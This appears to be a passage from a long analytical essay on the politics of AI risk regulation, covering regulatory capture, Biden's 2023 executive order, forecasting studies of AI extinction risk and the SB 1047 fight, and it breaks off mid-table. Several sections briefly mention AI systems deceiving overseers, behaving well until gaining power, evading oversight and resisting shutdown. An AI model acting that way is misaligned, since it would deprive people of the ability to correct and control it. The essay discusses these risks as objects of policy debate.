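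### Open models and concentrated power

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Licensing is hard to apply to such models because an agency can order a company to switch off a service on its own computers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. A strict licensing law might therefore keep developers from releasing the most capable open models.

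Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October of lobbying for that. He wrote on Twitter that if they succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe: "a small number of companies will control AI". Some people who worried about corporate power were not particularly attached to free markets. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told the May hearing that he found the existing concentration of technology companies "really terrifying", and Marcus warned of a technocracy combined with oligarchy.

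In Hendrix's transcript, Altman told Booker that only a few companies would be able to afford the most advanced models, which was dangerous in some ways but left the public with fewer developers to watch. People who mainly fear losing control of AI may welcome that, while people who mainly fear those who control it will want the technology spread widely, even if a few users do harm with it. The second group can believe AI is dangerous and still think that abuse by a handful of companies, or by the officials who license them, is the more likely disaster.

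### The regulatory capture argument

Andreessen, LeCun, Hawley and Bryson all suspected that powerful companies would turn regulation to their own advantage, though they wanted very different things from government. Their suspicion is easier to judge when broken into separate claims.

One claim is that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. If a license cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company spending $1 billion on a model could easily afford it, but a startup with $5 million would have nothing left to build with. Altman's exemption partly addresses this, since the startup would pay nothing while its models stayed below the threshold. But the startup would have to pay the full cost as soon as it built something good enough to compete with OpenAI, which is when OpenAI would benefit most from protection against competitors.

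Another claim is that established firms will shape the rules because they employ the experts and know the technology best. Blumenthal's warning about agencies without scientific expertise supports this. Neither claim depends on anyone's motives, since a badly designed licensing law could have protected Altman's company even if he was sincere.

Critics often add that the companies are exaggerating the danger in order to get such a law. That accusation needs evidence about how the companies behave. Evidence for it would include firms publicly demanding regulation while lobbying against rules that would cost them money, or supporting licensing only on terms their rivals couldn't meet. Evidence against it would include firms backing rules that hurt them more than their competitors, or people with nothing to gain giving the same warning.

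The evidence from 2023 on whether the warnings were sincere is mixed. *AI Risks*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2023), reports that while executives were calling for regulation in Washington, large American companies pleaded with European lawmakers to spare their general-purpose AI from the AI Act's tightest rules. This casts doubt on the companies' sincerity, but it also weakens the claim that they expected to profit from regulation. Other facts suggest that the warnings were sincere. Hinton had left Google that May so that he could speak freely, Bengio was a university professor, and Altman had talked about AI ending the world in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and had a lead to defend.

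Altman's later conduct complicates both stories. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) described as very different from his earlier testimony. Lima-Strong (2025) described him and other executives as urging a hands-off approach. If Altman had wanted licensing mainly to keep competitors out, he had at least as much reason to want it in 2025, when he faced more of them. But the change suggests that his enthusiasm for regulation depended on the political mood. Some safety advocates were scathing. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of opposing all meaningful regulation and acting as if AI posed no major risks.

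Suppose the critics are right about the motive. It still does not follow that the warning is false. A drug company that warns about counterfeit pills profits from the warning, and counterfeit pills kill people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a self-interested warning should count:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) ÷ P(warning if there is none)

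Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning leaves the estimate at 10%. An independent scientist might be three times as likely to warn if the danger was real as if it wasn't, and that warning would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The capture argument can therefore be a good reason to ignore what Altman says about extinction, but not to think extinction less likely than the other evidence suggests.

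Reassurance from people with a stake in AI deserves the same skepticism. TIME reported that Andreessen's firm, a16z, invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten others in 2023. The firm later built its own political program, which a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* justifies as necessary to protect new companies from "baptists and bootleggers".

Safety advocates had two main replies. They said the pause they proposed would have hit the market leaders first, so it was poorly suited to protecting them. They also argued that the risk of regulatory capture was a reason to write better laws. Marcus, who told senators that capture was an obvious danger, wanted scientists from outside the companies to review models before and after release. Neither reply shows that a US agency would stay independent, but they do show that someone can take both AI risk and regulatory capture seriously, in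 which case which law is passed matters more than which side they take.

### Three factions

In an early attempt to explain the whole dispute over AI, Schneier and Sanders wrote that it was also "a contest about control and power", over who gets resources and who answers for harm. They sorted the participants into three factions. Doomsayers fear extinction. Reformers worry about present injustices, such as racist policing and badly paid contractors in Kenya who do traumatic work for OpenAI. Warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and some for money. They sympathized most with the reformers, and proposed greater transparency, tougher limits on corporate power and a "public option", meaning AI that a public body develops as a counterweight to the companies.

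The essay usefully shows how language reveals allegiances, since one camp talks about safety, another about ethics and another about security. Its case that extinction is less urgent is weaker, because it relies mainly on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's assurance that people will see the threat coming and have time to change course. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that many forecasters by then expected human-level AI within ten years, so worrying about it no longer required any special concern for the distant future.

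The factions also don't fit everyone. Altman appears among the warriors although he had signed the extinction statement, and accelerationists have no category of their own. More importantly, the factions omit distrust of government. Schneier and Sanders examine at length how companies might abuse AI but hardly consider what a state might do with it, even though their public option would have the government build it. The state's failings were central for Andreessen, and for Hawley when he talked about captured agencies.

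### Biden's executive order

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023, so the first binding federal rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, came from President Biden's executive order of 30 October. The order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly five times outsiders' estimates for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in under twelve days.

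The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft of the weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release models, so the requirement was much weaker than the license Altman had described. The order still reflected the concern about losing control, since it listed the ability to evade human oversight through deception among the dangers that defined the models covered, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which counts against the fear, at least in this case, that attention to extinction would crowd out present harms. The order's only action on open models was to commission a study.

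Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a law passed in 1950, when the Korean War began. It lets presidents direct industry to meet defense needs and collect information about what industry can produce. Biden used the power to collect information, which the Commerce Department had long used to survey suppliers. Requiring companies to report safety tests on commercial software on a continuing basis stretched that power considerably.

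Many Republicans objected to stretching the law this way. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", where critics argued that Biden had turned an emergency law into a tool of peacetime regulation without asking Congress. This objection concerns who may make the rules, and it would hold even if p were 50%. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The first complaint is about C, the benefits society gives up, and the second is about the ideology of the people in charge. None of these objections required a view on whether AI might end humanity. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

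People sometimes raise legal objections to a rule because they don't want any rule at all. One test is whether they would support similar requirements if Congress enacted them. Hawley had already shown such support in September 2023, four months after he told Altman that agencies get captured. He and Blumenthal published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license the most advanced AI models, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to guard against capture. The framework also kept his earlier proposal to let people sue.

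## 2022 to 2025: why experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing law in May 2023, 22 people were partway through an eight-week project to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. They debated how likely a catastrophe was and did not have to support or oppose a bill. Such studies come closer to isolating disagreement about danger than hearings and open letters do. But the main ones did not report participants' political views, so they do not show how much politics contributes to that disagreement.

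### The 2022 tournament

The 2023 study followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records at predicting nearer events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group substantially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

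Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But across all 38 questions with known answers,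 which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on existential risk. The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction, because someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

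### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group consisted of 11 specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. The "skeptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

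| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years, median | 30% | 40% |

At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich world would not count, even if humanity never regained control. When the researchers asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32%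 in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

The skeptics' arguments do not fully explain the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. They thought catastrophe was less likely because they now expected society, including governments, to do more about the risk.

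Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for the lack of convergence. This kind of stubbornness also isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in such collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers.

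### What would have changed their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The best one they shared was whether METR (then named ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as resisting attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

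A question can matter a great deal to someone and still be unlikely to move them far. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned person starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, which is four times as likely, their estimate rises only to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original 25%, as they must for anyone whose beliefs are consistent:

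0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but couldn't rule out conformity.

Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, or about assumptions that no near-term event would test. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

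These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The researchers did not calculate how much of the gap came from these worldviews, which may not account for all of the 95% that the best crux left unexplained.

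The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%, but that question also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as very low well-being or a large fall in population. Many skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

The institute reported no measure of political views in this study, so the study cannot show whether politics explains the gap. Politics would most obviously affect expectations about how society will respond, because these depend partly on trust in governments. The two sides also came from different social circles. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists lean left, but meetup attendance is a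 very poor measure of political views. To test the role of politics properly, researchers would ask people about their trust in government beforehand and then check whether the answers predicted their forecasts.

### Unfamiliarity as an explanation

Skeptical experts may doubt the risk because they haven't come across the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about how well they knew AI safety terms and whether they agreed with nine statements based on common objections.

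Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

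Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the evidence for them is a set of correlations between answers, and many experts may hold parts of both. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

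Many of the experts did not know basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those familiar with it believed that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

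Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. It is just as plausible that people who are already worried read more about AI safety and pick up its terms. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who need the vocabulary for their work. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, which for some was a summary of the safety argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but their opinions barely changed. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against Field's explanation. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to summarize the other side's case, and their final estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.12%. Unfamiliarity can't explain their skepticism, though it may explain some skepticism among people who have studied the subject less.

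The sample also limits what the survey can show about experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and only 87 reached the final third of the questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

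Field reported no question about politics either, though politics came up in some written comments. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another, explaining what was wrong with the assigned passage, complained that the United States was copying "the incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting AI. Two comments are weak evidence, but they suggest a question about politics would have been worth including.

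### What experts forecast in 2026

These estimates are now several years old, and AI has since advanced faster than most of the forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its newest risk estimates come from a survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. The question was whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how quickly AI improves before 2030:

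| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. The specialists' forecast did not assume a particular rate of AI progress. The comparison suggests that much of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress. Two people with the same views on controlling AI could give probabilities that differ by a factor of five because only one of them expects rapid progress. The comparison does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panels and questions differ.

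Superforecasters and experts have moved closer on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8. Superforecasters raised their average forecast from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while experts went from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters are also slightly more likely than experts to expect AI to cause a disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, at 70% against 62%. Neither question is about extinction, on which the groups may still disagree widely.

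Experts and superforecasters on the panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Some forecasters reasoned that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. These predictions do not show which policies the forecasters support. A libertarian might see the risk of authoritarianism as a reason to keep AI away from governments, while a social democrat might see it as a reason for stronger democratic control. The institute's summaries do not break the forecasts down by political views, so the newer figures cannot show how politics affects forecasts either.

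### AI as a normal technology

Some skeptics refuse to give a probability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements resolved the question. But they argue that AI has no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate a probability.

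Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger because, they argue, organizations hand over important decisions gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer to worries about an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but a weaker one to worries about an AI that behaves perfectly until it has enough power, because such a system would pass the early tests. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using several layers of defense.

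They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licensing, export controls and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and that if everyone relied on a few companies' models, a single flaw could do damage everywhere. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and limit harm. Measures to build it include better cybersecurity, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

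They also have a political objection. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a high p(doom) among experts cannot justify licensing without evidence that could persuade reasonable people who don't share the experts' assumptions.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not libertarians, credit regulation with ending dangerous competition in industries such as mining and aviation, and they worry that companies will use AI in ways that increase inequality. They would mostly regulate the use of AI rather than its development, apart from measures such as transparency rules. A survey question about support for "AI regulation" alone would not capture this distinction.

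*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues against licensing. It predicts that controls will keep expanding as dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and it challenges supporters to specify where they would stop. It cites encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

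Their alternative, resilience, also depends heavily on government. They concede that it requires lawmakers to provide money and agencies to work together, and that the federal government is not known for doing this well. Someone who thinks governments are both dangerous and incompetent therefore has reason to doubt both licensing, which gives officials more power to forbid things, and resilience, which requires them to be more competent.

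### Agreement without a shared probability

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor issued a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*. In that widely read scenario, AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Only two months before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) had included a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

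*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, shows large disagreements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo's p(doom) is around 70%, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such numbers are meaningful.

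Yet all five wanted the law to require developers of frontier AI to disclose their safety measures. They supported regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. They also wanted governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly, though only Kokotajlo's side expected this to produce an explosion in capabilities.

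The two sides agree on this policy even though they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Under the decision rule, transparency can be worthwhile at almost any p because it imposes little burden and gives officials few powers to abuse. The two sides can also want the same information for different purposes, with one looking for early signs of a runaway AI and the other for evidence of how people actually misuse the technology.

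The case is limited evidence because the five were looking for common ground, and nobody reported their party loyalties or general views on government, so they may have been more alike politically than the wider public is. They also agreed about much of the near future, and all five thought AI able to match top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029.

None of the shared proposals would let a government stop a company from training or releasing a model. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four colleagues went much further, calling for a worldwide delay of superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Part of their plan (more transparency, and power spread across more companies and countries) fits well with what Narayanan and Kapoor want, but the delay would require someone with the authority to slow research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani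 and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central" to managing AI's risks.

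## 2024: the coalitions for and against California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 included disclosure of safety measures, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Kokotajlo's side and his critics agreed on in 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had been able to agree about the danger without agreeing on a law, but SB 1047 gave them a specific law to accept or reject.

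### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to very few models because it covered only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Biden's executive order used the same computing threshold but had no minimum cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

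The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale by an AI acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime. This last category comes close to the loss of control that AI safety advocates fear, though the definition did not mention extinction.

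Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Developers could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

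Under SB 1047, developers would judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and they would not need a license. Their first statement of compliance would be due within 30 days after release. If a violation caused injury, death, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop.

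Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from telling the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the thresholds. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, as a precaution against regulatory capture. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which resembled the "public option" Schneier and Sanders had proposed.

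### How amendments weakened it

Lawmakers amended the bill ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The first version centered on a "positive safety determination", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A developer could make one only if it reasonably believed that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one.

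The biggest cuts to the bill came in August, after months of complaints from the industry. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the changes. The earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that could charge developers fees and to which they would certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed the office, the fees and the threat of perjury. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a standard used in negligence law, and barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. They reduced CalCompute to a plan for a computing cluster, conditional on state funding. One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

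In the decision rule's terms, the August amendments lowered the cost to innovation (C) and the danger of abuse by officials (q × A). They probably also lowered the share of risk the bill would remove (r), because the amended bill relied more on the fear of penalties after an accident.

### The supporters

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the risks of powerful AI were "very real" and that he wanted "legislation with real teeth". A letter from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

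Elon Musk wrote in August that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. His company, xAI, was building models large enough for the bill to cover. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president the month before, which made him an odd ally for two other supporters of the bill, Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, actors with a long record of left-wing campaigning. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, wrote to Newsom in support. Actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of their faces and voices, but SB 1047 did not address those. More than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement for the bill, arguing that it would protect the public as a whole.

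Most of Silicon Valley's big companies and investors opposed SB 1047, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests, but at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that testing for those risks was feasible.

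Some people supported the bill for reasons that did not depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, wanted to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power".

### The opponents

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, was the best-known politician to oppose the bill. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, including Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored proven harms such as discrimination and faked sexual images. AI ethics researchers had made the same complaint about the extinction statement.

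Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern AI boom, argued in Fortune that the bill would "stifle our open-source community" and hamper university research without solving the problems it addressed. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, thought lawmakers should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb. The analogy works well for fraud or fake pornography, where somebody chooses to do harm, but less well for an AI that acts on its own, because a motor doesn't make decisions.

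OpenAI warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state, and said that rules on catastrophic risk should come from the federal government. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had proposed federal licensing to the Senate, a much stronger measure than anything in SB 1047. His company's preference for federal rules is consistent with that proposal, but fighting a milder bill also fits the suspicion that OpenAI mostly supported rules that were not close to passing. Its opposition does not fit the theory that the largest companies wanted this particular law as protection from startups.

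Meta objected that the bill would expose developers of open models to liability for what other people did with them. The final text partly met this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But developers still had to assess, before release, what might happen if somebody removed a model's safeguards, which anyone can try to do with an open model. Lessig, by contrast, thought the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

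Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, said the bill would burden startups with "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". The computing threshold could shift, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation, so a startup would have needed a very large budget before the bill treated it as the developer of a new covered model. The firm argued more persuasively that the bill could hurt startups indirectly, because they build on open models that large companies might stop releasing.

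### Anthropic's position

In July, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. The company wanted the state to drop the Frontier Model Division, and to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than enforce safety standards in advance. The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted, and it changed its position.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though news reports often described it as support. Nothing in these events suggests that Anthropic changed its estimate of the danger. It had asked for a less intrusive law and weighed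 the new version's benefits against its drawbacks.

### What they were arguing about

Sorted by the part of the decision rule they dispute, twelve of the public arguments look like this:

| Who | Side | Argument | Probability of harm (p) | Whether the bill reduces it (r) | Cost to innovation or open models (C) | Danger of the new power (q × A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | For | The risks are real and need a law with teeth | ✓ | ✓ | | |
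| Musk | For | AI could endanger the public, like other regulated products | ✓ | | | |
| AI company employees | For | Severe risks may come soon, and testing is feasible | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Wiener | For | The bill only turns companies' existing promises into law | | | ✓ | |
| Lessig | For | Open models would become safer and more popular | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| LeCun | Against | Existential risk is an illusion, and the bill would kill open models | ✓ | | ✓ | |
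| Lofgren | Against | The bill puts hypothetical risks before proven ones | ✓ | | | |
| Li | Against | It would hurt open-source and academic work without solving the problem | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Ng | Against | The law should target harmful uses, not the technology | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| OpenAI | Against | It would drive talent away, and Washington should set the rules | | | ✓ | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Changing thresholds would burden startups | | | ✓ | ✓ |
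| Newsom | Against | A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Eight of the twelve arguments fit two columns. Ng's does because he thinks a law aimed at the technology would burden harmless uses and still miss many harmful ones. LeCun's two claims are independent, since a bill could kill open models whether or not AI threatens humanity. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint is partly about expense and partly about officials who can change the rules, and it fits the last column only on a generous reading.

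Some arguments do not fit entirely within the table. Lofgren's is partly about ordinary harms (H), which she wanted the law to address first. OpenAI's preference for federal rules concerns which government should act. Wiener's claim strengthens his case on cost but weakens it on r, because a law that requires only what companies already do will not remove much risk. His best answer would be that companies can break a promise more easily than a law.

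Six of the seven opponents argued about cost, and only LeCun and Lofgren disputed the danger. Almost nobody in this group warned that California might abuse its new powers, although that fear is central to the libertarian case against regulation. The selection favors famous people and large organizations, so the proportions might differ among the hundreds of others who took a side. People's public arguments are also not always their real reasons. An investor who thinks the probability of existential catastrophe is zero may still prefer to talk about startups, because it is easier to persuade legislators that a bill will hurt small companies than that there is nothing to worry about.

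### The polls

Both sides said the public agreed with them, and both had polls to prove it.

| Who ran or paid for the poll | Support for the bill or its main proposal | What the question emphasized |
|---|---|---|
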